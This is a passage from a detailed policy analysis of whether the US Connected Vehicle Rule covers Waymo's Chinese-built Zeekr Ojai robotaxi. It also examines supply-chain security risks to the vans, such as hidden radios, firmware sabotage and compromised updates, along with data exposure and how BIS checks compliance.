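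The rule, as published in the eCFR, contains three bans. The ownership ban, which stopped Polestar's sales, also bars Chinese-controlled manufacturers from running a robotaxi service in the United States. The software ban bars any manufacturer from importing or selling a finished connected car that contains certain Chinese software. Both start with model year 2027. The hardware ban bars companies from importing Chinese connectivity hardware for cars, such as modems, and most of it starts with model year 2030.

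Waymo's public position has become more specific. In August 2024, before BIS had proposed the rule, Waymo said it would wait for the final text and that its self-driving system was "designed and assembled in America", according to TechYes. This statement didn't address the modem. In January 2025 Waymo supported the final rule and expected it not to affect the Zeekr vans, according to *Waymo says its China-made, next-gen vehicle platform is still a go*. By September 2026 it had told Axios that it complies because it installs both the driving and the connectivity technology itself.

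In these statements Waymo claims to obey the rule. It does not claim that robotaxi companies are exempt.

### What crosses the border

The rule defines a vehicle as "connected" if it has hardware and software for communicating wirelessly with any other network or device. Waymo says that only "non-connected base vehicles" enter the country, according to Gadget Review. AutoGuide's *Waymo Opens Zeekr Ojai Robotaxi to All US Riders* reports that the vans arrive without Chinese connectivity hardware or sensors. If so, the vans are not connected vehicles when Waymo imports them, and the software ban on imports does not apply.

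However, the definition sets no minimum range or frequency, so a Bluetooth chip behind a cabin screen could be enough to make the van connected. Radio tyre-pressure sensors might be enough too, although they usually transmit below 450 megahertz, and the rule regulates connectivity equipment only above that frequency. Waymo's statements are too general to rule out every small radio.

If Zeekr did leave a modem in the van, the van being unfinished would not exempt it from the hardware ban. In the commentary published with the rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the ban covers parts already built into a vehicle, whether "incomplete or completed".

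The hardware ban exempts parts that arrive inside a connected vehicle with a model year before 2030. Until then, a Chinese modem could lawfully enter the country in a Zeekr van, even though the software running it might be illegal in the finished car. The hardware ban therefore does not currently require the van to be fully disconnected.

The ban will eventually also apply to the modem that Waymo fits in Mesa, if that modem or its parts are imported. In one of BIS's examples, an American company imports a communications unit assembled in a third country, and the import is illegal because the unit contains a single microcontroller made in China. Waymo would have to know its suppliers' suppliers in that much detail by model year 2030, or by 2029 for parts not tied to a model year.

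### Who completes the van

Under the rule, a completed connected vehicle is one that needs no further manufacturing to perform its intended function, and adding an automated driving system counts as manufacturing. The Ojai's function is to carry passengers without a driver, which it cannot do until Waymo has finished its work in Mesa. On this reading, Waymo, an American company, completes the vehicle in Arizona.

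At the border, Waymo's legal case depends more on the van's lack of a radio than on its lack of a self-driving system. A van without a radio isn't connected, so it cannot be a completed connected vehicle, even if the rest of it is finished. Someone could argue that a van without a self-driving system is already complete, because it has a steering wheel, brakes and a motor, and a person could drive it. BIS itself writes about companies that buy an "otherwise completed" car and then add self-driving software.

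Under the rule's commentary, a company that imports "connected vehicles" for sale counts as a manufacturer, but the binding text uses the narrower phrase "completed connected vehicles". The binding text governs, and the software ban uses the same phrase. The difference could matter only if the van has a radio.

Waymo almost certainly counts as a manufacturer if its robotaxi service counts as a sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first proposed to cover only companies that build or import connected cars, but in the final rule it added companies that install self-driving software on them. BIS explained that it wanted to include firms that buy "otherwise completed (and compliant)" vehicles and install their own system, which is close to what Waymo does. The word "compliant" suggests that BIS expected the purchased vehicle to meet the rule's requirements before anyone modified it.

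Only a "U.S. person" can be a manufacturer under the rule, and Zeekr does not become one by building vans in Ningbo for an American customer. Polestar, by contrast, sold cars to Americans through a US subsidiary. The ownership ban covers that kind of business even if the cars are made in the United States. In one of BIS's examples, a Chinese-owned company that builds cars in the United States with technology from a supplier with no Chinese ties still needs a specific authorization to sell them.

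The handover from Zeekr to Waymo could complicate this. According to Plant's *Waymo and Zeekr to collaborate on all-electric, autonomous ride-hailing vehicle*, the plan in 2021 was for Waymo to take delivery of the vans in the United States. If an American subsidiary of Geely had imported them and handed them over to Waymo, that subsidiary would be both a US person and Chinese-controlled, but recent reports describe Waymo as the importer. Even a Geely subsidiary would violate the ownership ban only if it sold completed connected vehicles, and a van without a radio is not one.

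### Whether Waymo sells anything

The rule defines a manufacturer as someone who builds, imports or modifies vehicles "for sale in the United States". Waymo, however, keeps its vans and charges passengers for rides. In its 2026 filing with the California regulator, Waymo describes a passenger service that it provides under its own permit.

Under the rule, selling a new completed connected vehicle means distributing it, for a price, for purchase, lease or use in "other commercial operations". A company that finishes a van and then runs it does not obviously distribute it, and nobody pays Waymo for the van. On a literal reading, therefore, Waymo might not be a manufacturer.

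Under that reading, running your own fleet is never a sale, so an American robotaxi company could buy disconnected vans and fit them with Chinese driving software in Arizona without breaking the software ban or the ownership ban. BIS is very unlikely to have intended that, because keeping Chinese self-driving software out of American cars is one of the main purposes of the software ban.

BIS wrote that it put "other commercial operations" in the definition to cover robotaxi and ride-hailing services run by Chinese-controlled companies, even where nobody buys or leases a car. It then added an explicit ban to the final rule that covers only those companies' services. Waymo's lawyers could argue that BIS would not have needed this ban if every robotaxi service already counted as a sale. But BIS said it added the ban for clarity, which weakens that argument. It is safer to assume that an Ojai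 entering commercial service counts as a sale and that Waymo must comply with the software ban.

### Whose software it carries

The software ban applies to covered software, meaning programs with a foreign interest that directly enable a car's connectivity or automated driving. If Waymo supplies all of this software and none of it comes from a Chinese-controlled company, the Ojai complies with the ban.

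Zeekr's programs for the brakes, steering and battery are probably outside the ban. The rule exempts firmware, and one of BIS's examples is the software embedded in a CAN controller, the part that connects a control unit to the car's internal network. The software ban therefore does not affect someone who buys that part from a foreign supplier. BIS also declined some commenters' requests to add battery management systems to the rule, because they normally have no wireless link of their own.

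BIS first proposed to cover software that "supports" automated driving, but changed this to "directly enables" after companies asked for a narrower definition. A critic could still argue that a steering controller "directly enables" automated driving because the Waymo Driver cannot turn the van without one, but the change in wording makes this less convincing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that there is no bright line between firmware and the software layers above it. For unclear cases, it tells companies to consider whether the program runs on a system's main processor or on a small peripheral chip. A simple brake controller looks like a peripheral chip. A large Zeekr computer that managed several functions and translated the Waymo Driver's commands would be harder to classify, and public descriptions of the Ojai don't make clear whether it has one.

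A single Chinese component can make an entire self-driving program illegal, because BIS refused to set a minimum amount of Chinese code. Components that date from before 17 March 2026 are exempt as long as no company controlled by a foreign adversary alters or maintains them afterwards. Zeekr started building the vans in December 2024, so some of its code may be exempt even if the rule would otherwise cover it. Any components Zeekr updated now would lose the exemption.

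BIS chose not to restrict the physical parts of the self-driving system, and it also left lidar, radar and cameras out of the rule. Waymo could therefore use Chinese sensors on an Ojai without breaking this rule, though their origin may be a reasonable security question. BIS accepted that Chinese lidar might carry risks and said it could regulate lidar separately.

The definition also excludes software with no foreign interest. BIS says that a company adding a driving system with such software does not have to file a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that the technology does not come from companies under Chinese or Russian control. If the software in the Ojai's driving and connectivity systems is entirely American, Waymo may not have to file a declaration about it before the hardware ban begins.

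Few large programs are likely to be that purely American. In one of BIS's examples, an American developer builds software with a foreign company's development kit and needs the same kit to update it. BIS considers that dependence a foreign interest. But foreign shareholders who don't control a company do not, by themselves, create a duty to file.

### Which vans are new enough

Many of the Ojais on the road are probably exempt from the software and ownership bans, which do not cover vehicles from before model year 2027. According to AutoTechInsight, most of the vans that had arrived by August 2026 were imported that year. Vans built in 2025 are almost certainly 2025 or 2026 models. Those built in 2026 could be 2026 or 2027 models, and the import figures do not show which.

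Part of the answer to Fix's question may be that the rule's main bans did not yet apply to most of the vans on the street when the column appeared in November 2026.

This won't protect Waymo for long. The rule limits production under one model year label to 24 months, so Zeekr could delay the 2027 label only temporarily. The rule will cover many of the Zeekr vans Waymo needs for its planned expansion.

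It is also unclear whether the rule covers vans that wait in Mesa to be completed. It exempts a completed connected vehicle "manufactured prior to model year 2027", but does not specify which stage of manufacturing counts when one company builds the van and another completes it. Waymo mainly argues that it completes the vehicle in Arizona, but for a van built in 2026 and finished in 2027, it would prefer to use the year the van was built in Ningbo. The original label probably determines whether the exemption applies, because the rule defines model year without regard to the calendar year of production.

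### The argument that the rule does reach the Ojai

BIS's own commentary offers the best support for the view that the rule already forbids the Ojai. Companies asked BIS to exempt manufacturers that work on behalf of an American company, regardless of where the self-driving and connectivity technology came from. BIS refused. It wrote that Chinese-controlled manufacturers of this kind "are subject to this rule", because they are an integral part of the American company's operations and would prolong the risks that the rule is meant to reduce. Zeekr fits this description because it is Chinese-controlled and builds vans for Waymo, an American company.

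BIS also refused a request that came even closer to Waymo's situation. Commenters, whom BIS does not name, wanted it to confirm that the rule does not apply to a company that hires another firm to build vehicles with the company's self-driving system for use in its own business. BIS said that such contracts "could, but may not necessarily", involve a sale, depending on details such as who has custody of the vehicle and legal rights over it while the manufacturer has it. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* (2025), a law firm's summary for businesses, lists both answers among the rule's notable clarifications.

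BIS also rejected a general exemption for carmakers that build connected vehicles in China under strict security standards. It preferred to judge those cases individually through specific authorizations. A critic could reasonably ask why Waymo should not have to go through this process when Volvo and Polestar did.

The main problem with this argument is that the binding rule contains no matching ban. BIS wrote that it had updated the regulation to clarify the position of outside manufacturers, but no provision in the final text mentions them. The software and ownership bans apply to US persons and to completed connected vehicles. A court may use an agency's commentary to interpret an unclear regulation, but not to add a ban that the regulation lacks.

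The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) reasoning also applies to Waymo less well than the quotation suggests. BIS objects to a Chinese manufacturer installing connectivity hardware or covered software because the manufacturer then "supplies" it, even if somebody else designed it. In BIS's example, a Chinese contractor builds complete cars for an American brand and installs both kinds of technology, so the brand cannot import the cars without an authorization. If Waymo's account is true, Zeekr installs neither the connectivity hardware nor the covered software.

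The critics still have a narrower argument, which depends on what work Zeekr did. In another example, BIS treats a Chinese joint venture that chooses the suppliers, integrates the parts and tests prototypes as a supplier of restricted technology. Zeekr designed its van for Waymo's system. If it also selected or tested the connectivity equipment, or wrote software that forms part of the automated driving system, Waymo's position would be much weaker. Waymo has said publicly who installs the equipment, but less about how the two companies divided the earlier engineering work.

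To resolve the doubt, a manufacturer can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a planned transaction. BIS should issue it within 60 days unless it needs longer or declines. The company can rely on the opinion if it disclosed the facts fully and they have not changed. BIS can also, on its own initiative, notify a company that its activity "could constitute a prohibited transaction" and so needs a specific authorization. The rule does not require BIS to publish these opinions or notices, so an unpublished one about the Ojai could exist. Waymo's January 2025 and September 2026 statements gave the company's own interpretation and cited no opinion or notice from BIS.

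Waymo has the better argument based on the rule's text. But it is reasonable for Fix to ask regulators for an exact explanation, because the answer depends on technical facts that BIS, unlike the public, can demand from Waymo.

### Four vehicles compared

A car's place of assembly does not determine whether it can be sold in the United States. The Polestar 3 and the Volvo EX90 are built on the same line in South Carolina, but only the Volvo received permission. Waymo's van is built in Ningbo, China, and may not need permission.

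American brands may also need authorization. Ford's joint venture with the Chinese carmaker Changan began building the Lincoln Nautilus in Hangzhou for American buyers with the 2024 model year, and Ford is among the companies that have sought authorizations. The last row of the table uses BIS's joint-venture example instead of a real car, because a real car's software arrangements are harder to establish.

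| Vehicle | Place of assembly | Seller or operator, and its owner | Connectivity and driving software | Outcome from model year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polestar 3 | South Carolina | Polestar, majority-owned by Geely Holding | Same as the EX90's, according to Polestar | BIS refused authorization |
| Volvo EX90 | South Carolina | Volvo Cars, majority-owned by Geely Holding | Same as the Polestar 3's, according to Polestar | BIS granted authorization |
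| Ojai | Ningbo, then Mesa | Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet | Waymo's, according to Waymo | Allowed without authorization, if Waymo's account is accurate |
| BIS's example of a joint-venture car | Not specified; the venture is based in China | An American carmaker | Supplied through the Chinese joint venture | Banned without authorization |

The Ojai and the joint-venture car both involve a Chinese manufacturer working for an American company. They differ legally in who supplies the connectivity and driving systems. If Zeekr supplied them, Waymo would also need an authorization.

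## What a Chinese-built vehicle could still do after Waymo's work

An Ojai can comply with the Connected Vehicle Rule and still contain a dangerous part, because the rule exempts firmware and does not cover battery systems. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said that the imported vans have "no smarts, no connectivity", according to the Washington Free Beacon. He may well be right about connectivity, but "no smarts" cannot be literally true, because the control units in the brakes, steering and battery run software.

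The security of the finished robotaxi depends partly on what Zeekr's parts could do without a connection, and on whether they could get one. Without a connection, a part's firmware could still be designed to fail when triggered. A part could get a connection through a hidden radio or by using Waymo's. Zeekr could also supply harmful software later, through an update or a repair tool.

### What a test of Chinese buses found

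A test in Norway shows what a manufacturer can do when it keeps a connection to its vehicles. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, examined a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter called the test "Lion Cage" and ran it in a mine at Sandvika, according to Bus-News. Rock blocks phone signals, so testers underground can control what a vehicle connects to.

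Ruter tested whether anyone could spy through the buses' cameras and whether the supplier could interfere with the buses. The cameras had no internet connection and so could not send pictures out, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. But Yutong could remotely send software to its bus and run diagnostics on it. It could also reach the system that controls the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. ScandAsia reported that the VDL bus's software can be changed only through a physical connection, not over the air.

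Some later accounts are more alarming than Ruter's. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "remotely at will". But according to Fortune (2025), the Danish bus operator Movia cited newer findings by advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway, who concluded that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. These accounts are compatible if "control" means driving, since someone could cut a bus's power without being able to steer it.

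The advisers also said that the problem affects any vehicle with this kind of electronics, Chinese or not. Ruter's test does not contradict this. It compared a new Chinese bus that accepts remote updates with an older Dutch bus that does not. A new Dutch bus that accepted them would give its manufacturer similar access.

If Waymo's account is accurate, the Ojai's base vehicle is more like the Dutch bus than like Yutong's buses. Yutong can write new software years after selling a bus, choose which buses receive it and when, and check whether it worked. Zeekr would have to plan any sabotage before the van left Ningbo, or wait for someone in America to install its software by hand.

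Waymo also avoids a problem that operators of Chinese-made electric buses face. Removing the buses' SIM cards would prevent a remote shutdown but also disable other services the buses need, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Waymo can do without Zeekr's modem because it supplies its own.

In another respect, the Ojai is harder to protect than either bus. Ruter found the Yutong easy to isolate because its systems are loosely connected and its critical functions have a single link to the outside. Ruter's experts compared today's buses to a car from 2016 and warned that the risk will grow as buses gain driver assistance and autonomy. A robotaxi's computer has to command the brakes and steering constantly, so nobody can simply isolate them.

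### A hidden radio

A secret radio would need an antenna, power and a network that accepted it. Someone at Zeekr or one of its suppliers would have to build it into a part without Waymo noticing, perhaps in thousands of vans. This is possible because a radio chip is small and could be hard to spot among the many chips on a circuit board.

How much harm a radio could do depends on where it is installed. A radio in a seat heater with no link to the rest of the van might reveal the van's location and little else. One attached to the right part of the van's internal network could read the messages there and might be able to send its own. Zeekr would then have the kind of remote access that Waymo says it has removed.

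The main safeguard is inspection. Engineers can compare a part with its design, X-ray it or take it apart. They can also run a van in a shielded room and listen for transmissions, but they would miss a radio that stayed silent during the test. Taking apart ten vans would probably not reveal a device hidden in only a few of the thousands imported.

Such a radio, if found, would be strong evidence of wrongdoing. BIS noted in its commentary on the rule that sensors and internal network hardware "rarely have independent connectivity", so a cellular radio inside a brake controller would be hard to explain as ordinary engineering.

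Waymo is known to look for weak points, but its most detailed account is in an old safety report (Waymo, 2020). There, Waymo described how it reviews every possible access point to its self-driving system, from inside and outside the vehicle, and said it works with carmakers from the start to find weaknesses in the base vehicle.

That report describes a fleet of Chrysler minivans and came out before Waymo announced its partnership with Zeekr. Working with the manufacturer is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, but it would not help much if the manufacturer were hiding something. In a more recent statement, Waymo said that its vehicles undergo security testing but did not say whether anyone takes Zeekr's parts apart.

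### Firmware that fails on cue

Firmware sabotage would not need a connection. A control unit could work normally for years and then stop on a certain date or under certain conditions.

This would be a crude weapon, because nobody could change the plan or call it off once the van had left China, and the failed parts would point investigators towards Zeekr or its supplier. But every affected van could be set to fail on the same day.

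Ordinary testing is unlikely to catch firmware that misbehaves only under a particular condition, because the part works correctly until that condition arises. Someone would have to study the firmware, either by reading the supplier's source code or by working backwards from the compiled program, which is slow. Waymo could also replace the firmware or the whole unit, but there is no public information on whether it does.

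BIS warned that the threat "can grow significantly" when someone deliberately designs weaknesses into firmware or hardware. That warning was about connectivity equipment, where a hidden weakness could give an outsider access. A brake controller without a radio is less useful to an attacker, which is a fair reason to regulate it less strictly. But it can still fail at a dangerous moment.

Waymo's best-documented protection is its backup systems. According to Waymo's 2020 report, the Chrysler vehicles had a full second braking system and a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply. Waymo duplicated the CAN wiring for critical controls. A spare computer ran all the time and could bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one failed. The Ojai probably has similar equipment, because Waymo generally asks carmakers for redundant brakes and steering. If so, the Ojai should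 be able to stop safely when one part fails.

But engineers usually design backups for faults that happen separately. A steering motor and its spare will rarely wear out at the same moment, but two controllers running the same malicious program could fail together. A backup protects against sabotage only if the saboteur cannot reach both it and the primary system, for example because different companies wrote their firmware. Waymo's description mentions separate controllers and power supplies, but not separate suppliers. Since the redundant brakes and steering come with the vehicle, Zeekr may have supplied or chosen both the primary and backup systems.

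Faulty battery firmware would probably be less dangerous to passengers. It could cut the power that moves the van, as Ruter feared with the Yutong bus. But the Chrysler fleet had two independent power sources for its critical driving systems, and if the Ojai does too, it could still steer and brake to a halt.

### Using Waymo's connection

After Waymo's work in Mesa, the van has an outside connection that a Zeekr part might be able to use. The part would first have to get a message past whatever separates it from Waymo's computers, then make those computers send data out or let commands in. Because the modem communicates with Waymo over encrypted links, this would probably also require a flaw in Waymo's software.

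This route is probably the hardest, but it could do the most damage. A part that succeeded would let someone outside the van communicate with it in real time, with no suspicious radio for an inspector to find.

BIS describes a case in which security researchers with direct access to a carmaker's connectivity unit tampered with its processor and installed their own software. This gave them private user data and the credential that the car used to identify itself to the manufacturer's internal network. BIS doesn't name the carmaker.

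Waymo's hardware should be less exposed to Zeekr than the chip was to the researchers, who could work on it directly. Waymo installs its hardware after the van has left the factory, so an attack from a Zeekr part would have to go through the van's internal wiring.

The usual safeguard is a gateway, which might let a brake controller report wheel speed but not connect to the internet. Waymo listed several such measures in 2020, including limits on communication between critical systems and layers of protection against unauthorised steering and braking commands. It also said it monitors its vehicles for unusual behaviour.

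Waymo therefore follows the right principle. But it described these measures as protection against people with "limited physical access", such as passengers, and a manufacturer has much more access. The protection is strong if the Ojai's gateway treats Zeekr's parts as potentially hostile, but an attacker could get past it much more easily through a compromised part if the gateway trusts those parts because they came with the van.

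A gateway matters even if Zeekr is honest. According to BIS, Chinese regulations require companies, including makers of automotive systems, to report security flaws to the authorities before fixing them. The Chinese government could therefore learn of an accidental flaw in a Zeekr part, but it would still need a way to reach the part to exploit it.

### Updates and repair tools

Zeekr can also supply software after the sale. It has already updated the software of one recalled van, and a future fault in the brakes or battery could require new firmware from whoever wrote the original. Mechanics also plug diagnostic computers into cars, and these computers often run the carmaker's software.

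Either would let Zeekr put new code into a van that had already passed inspection. By then Zeekr might also know more about how Waymo uses the vehicle. The new code could do the same harm as firmware sabotaged at the factory, but the saboteur would not have to plan everything before the van shipped.

As an example of a compromised update, BIS cites an attack outside the car industry. Russian intelligence hackers broke into the American software company SolarWinds and hid malicious code in an update to its platform. The attack affected more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. Customers had no obvious reason to distrust the update because it came from their own supplier.

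Carmakers usually protect updates with a digital signature, which shows who issued the software and that nobody has altered it since. A signature blocks updates from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a harmful update signed by the issuer. Waymo would therefore need to examine each update to Zeekr's firmware and allow its vans to accept only versions it had approved.

Ruter is introducing a check of this kind, which can delay signals to a Yutong bus so that staff can see what an update contains before the bus receives it. Experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform that Yutong uses. The provider has since dealt with them, but they show that outsiders can get in through an update system even if the manufacturer means no harm.

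Waymo's 2020 report describes how its self-driving software goes through peer review and simulation, then tests on a few vehicles, and then a gradual release to the rest. A gradual release limits the damage from an update that fails immediately, but not from one programmed to fail at a later date. It is unclear whether Zeekr's firmware goes through a similar process.

### When many vans stop at once

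Several of these routes would most likely make vans stop and stay stopped. One stopped van is a nuisance, but an accident in China this year showed what happens when many stop together.

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu froze at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reported that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The cause was a malfunction, not sabotage. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide.

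Waymo had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco. Cars from its fleet of 800 to 1,000 blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, later complained that police and other responders had to move robotaxis themselves and were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". Waymo has since updated its software.

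Neither incident involved a compromised vehicle, but both show that a safe stop, the right response to a fault in one car, can cause harm if hundreds of cars do it together. Backup brakes would not prevent this, because they would turn a possible crash into an orderly stop that still blocks the road.

BIS warned of the same danger, saying that many cars failing together could block major roads. Sabotage could be worse than the Wuhan failure because the saboteur could choose when it happened, such as during an evacuation or a military crisis.

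Waymo currently uses two kinds of vehicle, which limits how far a fault in Zeekr's parts could spread. Waymo opened in Tampa with Jaguars, which such a fault would not affect. According to Axios, Denver and San Diego were the first cities Waymo served only with Ojais, so such a fault could stop the whole service there. As the Jaguars wear out, more cities will depend entirely on Ojais unless Waymo adds another vehicle, such as Hyundai's Ioniq 5.

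Recovery would also be slow. Remote assistants cannot move a stopped Waymo; only a US team that handles crashes and safety incidents can, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If the fault were in the steering or the battery, even that team might be unable to move the vans remotely, and somebody would have to tow each one.

### What the vans record and who can see it

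The risk to data is different because the most valuable recordings come from Waymo's equipment rather than Zeekr's. An Ojai has cameras, lidar, radar and outside microphones that detect sirens. Waymo's earlier vehicles could detect sirens from hundreds of feet away. Waymo also builds detailed three-dimensional maps that include kerbs, lane markings, crosswalk lengths and traffic light positions.

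Waymo also knows who its passengers are. The van may greet them with "Oh, hi" and their name, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Zeekr A No-Go, Waymo Ojai A Go* (2026). Someone with a passenger's name, pick-up point and destination could learn much more about that person than they could from a picture of a street.

BIS worries most about what such data would show in bulk. Location records from many cars could help an adversary work out where important infrastructure is and how it operates. Data from emergency vehicles could reveal those services' response times, and a robotaxi's cameras often capture emergency vehicles on the road.

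The data goes to Waymo, whose staff can examine video and other sensor recordings after a collision. Waymo says it shares none of this with Zeekr.

Carmakers routinely collect data from the cars they sell, and this is the most ordinary way data from an Ojai could reach China without any spying. BIS found that one prominent Chinese manufacturer, which it does not name, says in its American privacy policy that it stores personal data in the United States in principle but may transfer it to its headquarters in China. Zeekr cannot collect data this way if it has no connection to an Ojai and runs no servers for it.

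Zeekr's own parts should also record much less than Waymo's. A brake controller may record speed and braking, and a battery unit may record charging, but neither normally has a camera. Such a unit might keep a log that Zeekr could read if the part went back to China for repair. Zeekr could then learn something about how Waymo runs its fleet, but it would not see anyone's face. A hidden camera or microphone would be far more serious, and inspection is the safeguard against either, as it is against a hidden radio.

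Other companies and people can still be a weak point. Waymo's suppliers make components for the systems that handle the data, and a compromised chip in one of those systems would have more direct access to the recordings than anything from Zeekr. The rule might not prevent this, because it does not cover lidar, radar or cameras.

Waymo's remote assistants are a more visible concern. To advise a car, they presumably need to see at least some of its sensor data. Half of them work abroad, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, and Waymo has told the Senate that some are in the Philippines. Markey's office asked seven American companies about their remote staff and found that only Waymo had any overseas. It argues that these operations may fall under foreign law instead of American rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

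The Philippines is an American ally, so the more likely danger is that someone bribes an employee or hacks an office there. Waymo can reduce that risk by limiting what each worker sees and preventing anyone from saving the pictures. Public information about its remote staff doesn't show how much of this it does.

Remote staff can also influence how a car drives. Waymo told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its driving system can reject their suggestions. But Markey's office points to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Since the car acted on a mistake, it might also act on deliberately bad advice.

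### Whether anyone would try

BIS and Missy Cummings, the former federal safety adviser, warn about what a manufacturer could do. Neither reports a case of tampering in a Zeekr vehicle, and BIS acknowledges that many of the risks it describes are "forward-looking". This lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a well-hidden device or program might be found only by someone who took a van apart to look for it.

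BIS cites a study that documented five years of cases in which groups based in China installed malicious software on other electronic products before they were sold. These cases make the fear of tampering reasonable, but they don't show that Zeekr has done anything similar.

Zeekr's owner, Geely Holding, has good reasons not to sabotage Waymo's vehicles. Geely also owns most of Volvo Cars, and BIS can at any time withdraw Volvo's permission to sell cars in the United States. If investigators found one sabotaged part in a Waymo, Geely could lose Volvo's US sales and probably much of its trade in Europe.

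While BIS was drafting the rule, a commenter called the threats hypothetical and said that Chinese and Russian companies have an incentive not to exploit weaknesses in cars, because doing so could cause a conflict. BIS agreed that it might cause an unwanted conflict, but replied that the strategic benefit could outweigh the harm, so the risk of conflict was unlikely to rule out an attack altogether.

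Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different circumstances. Stopping some taxis in peacetime would gain China very little and could cost Geely a lot of money. The commercial argument is weakest in a war between China and the United States, when sabotage would be most useful, because Geely would probably have lost its American customers already and the decision might not be Geely's to make.

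But preparing for such a war does not require a Chinese-built van. BIS describes how Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state, broke into American infrastructure networks and hid there so it could disrupt them later. A group like that might find Waymo's servers a better target than Zeekr's parts. If it compromised the systems that send out Waymo's updates, it could reach the Jaguars as well as the Ojais, choose when to attack, and leave no tampered part that investigators could trace to Zeekr.

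## Who checks that the vehicles are secure

For the most part, Waymo checks its own vehicles. Several authorities can investigate an Ojai, and some require Waymo to certify things about it. But no federal rule requires anyone independent of Waymo to examine the van's electronics before it carries passengers. California relies on Waymo's own certification.

### What companies tell BIS

The Connected Vehicle Rule depends mainly on declarations of conformity, which are signed statements about where a car's technology comes from. Manufacturers file them for covered software, and importers file them for connectivity hardware such as modems. These declarations are still the main information BIS collects under the rule, according to *Connected Vehicles Submission* (Alagappan, 2026), a government paperwork filing from June.

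A manufacturer identifies its cars by make, model, trim and serial-number range, and certifies where the covered software came from. Under the rule in the eCFR, it also certifies that it has investigated its supply chain and has done everything it can to make suppliers hand over their records if BIS asks. Its evidence must include the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to the software. The chief executive or another authorized person signs the certification, and vouches for its contents only to the best of their knowledge.

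The declaration is due 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. If Waymo's first Ojai of model year 2027 enters service on 1 January 2027, and this counts as a sale, any declaration would have been due by 2 November 2026, the day before Fix's column appeared. In later years a short confirmation is enough if nothing important has changed. A software update does not by itself require a new declaration, even though it can change what a car does.

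BIS originally proposed collecting much more information. Companies would have had to send it full inventories of their hardware and software components, and a list of the outside servers that each car's connectivity hardware connects to, with the country where each server is located. Companies objected that the inventories contained trade secrets and that hackers might steal them from BIS. They also said they could not list every server because app providers control some of the connections.

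The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped both requirements. The company or a third party now keeps the supply-chain evidence and provides it on request. The objection about hackers was reasonable, since a government database of component lists for most new American cars would be a valuable target. Dropping the server list is harder to defend, because even an incomplete one would have helped BIS see where a car's data goes. BIS acknowledged that its new approach "requires an increased level of trust" in what companies certify.

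A declaration made in good faith can also be wrong. BIS found that carmakers usually know their direct suppliers well but know much less about their suppliers' suppliers, particularly for software. BIS still lets them rely on suppliers' statements. In July 2025, BIS added that assembling, packing or testing a part may count as supplying it, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*. Waymo would therefore need to know who assembled and tested its modem as well as who designed it.

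The larger limitation is that a declaration covers where technology comes from, not whether it is secure, and it leaves out firmware. BIS accepted that firmware carries similar security risks, but excluded it because parts usually arrive with firmware already installed, so banning Chinese firmware would in effect have banned Chinese parts. Checking a declaration from Waymo would therefore give BIS no information about the programs in Zeekr's brake and steering controllers.

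### How closely BIS looks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "may choose to verify" a declaration, but it does not have to. In its guidance, BIS tells companies that they will receive an automated confirmation and that it will contact them only if it needs more information. The confirmation acknowledges receipt of the declaration and does not mean that the government has approved the company's cars.

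Companies can choose whether to hire an outside assessor for a declaration. The assessor cannot be a Chinese- or Russian-controlled company, and BIS considers any financial ties between the assessor and its client. In the report, the assessor must at least identify the suppliers, explain the methods used and judge the company's compliance policies, all of which could be done without physically inspecting a car.

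BIS can demand more from a company that needs a specific authorization, because it can make an outside assessment a condition of approval. It could have required regular audits of Volvo's cars, for example, because Volvo needed an authorization. Waymo probably does not need one, so BIS would have no approval on which to set such a condition, even though Waymo's vans are built in China.

Companies must keep contracts, import records, invoices and assessors' reports for ten years. If BIS becomes suspicious, it can demand reports under oath, hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and documents, whether or not a company has filed anything. The subpoena provision does not mention vehicles or parts, so it is less clear that BIS could compel Waymo to hand over a van for testing.

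The maximum civil penalty was $368,136 per violation when BIS issued the rule, according to *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* (2025), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein. One such penalty would mean little to a company worth $126 billion, but if BIS counted every van as a separate violation, the penalties for 1,000 vans could reach $368 million. For a deliberate violation, a court can impose a fine of up to $1 million and send an individual to prison for up to 20 years. Lying in a declaration is a separate crime.

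A company that finds an honest mistake in its declaration has 60 days to correct it. But it cannot protect itself by refusing to ask questions, because the rule treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them.

In January 2025 BIS planned for a small operation, expecting about 430 declarations, authorization requests and requests for advice each year and allowing an average of 20 hours for each. That comes to 8,600 hours, or roughly four full-time employees. Two lawyers working half their time on the rule brought the total cost to about $1.3 million a year. An official can read a filing and question the company about it in 20 hours, but cannot take a car apart or study its software in that time.

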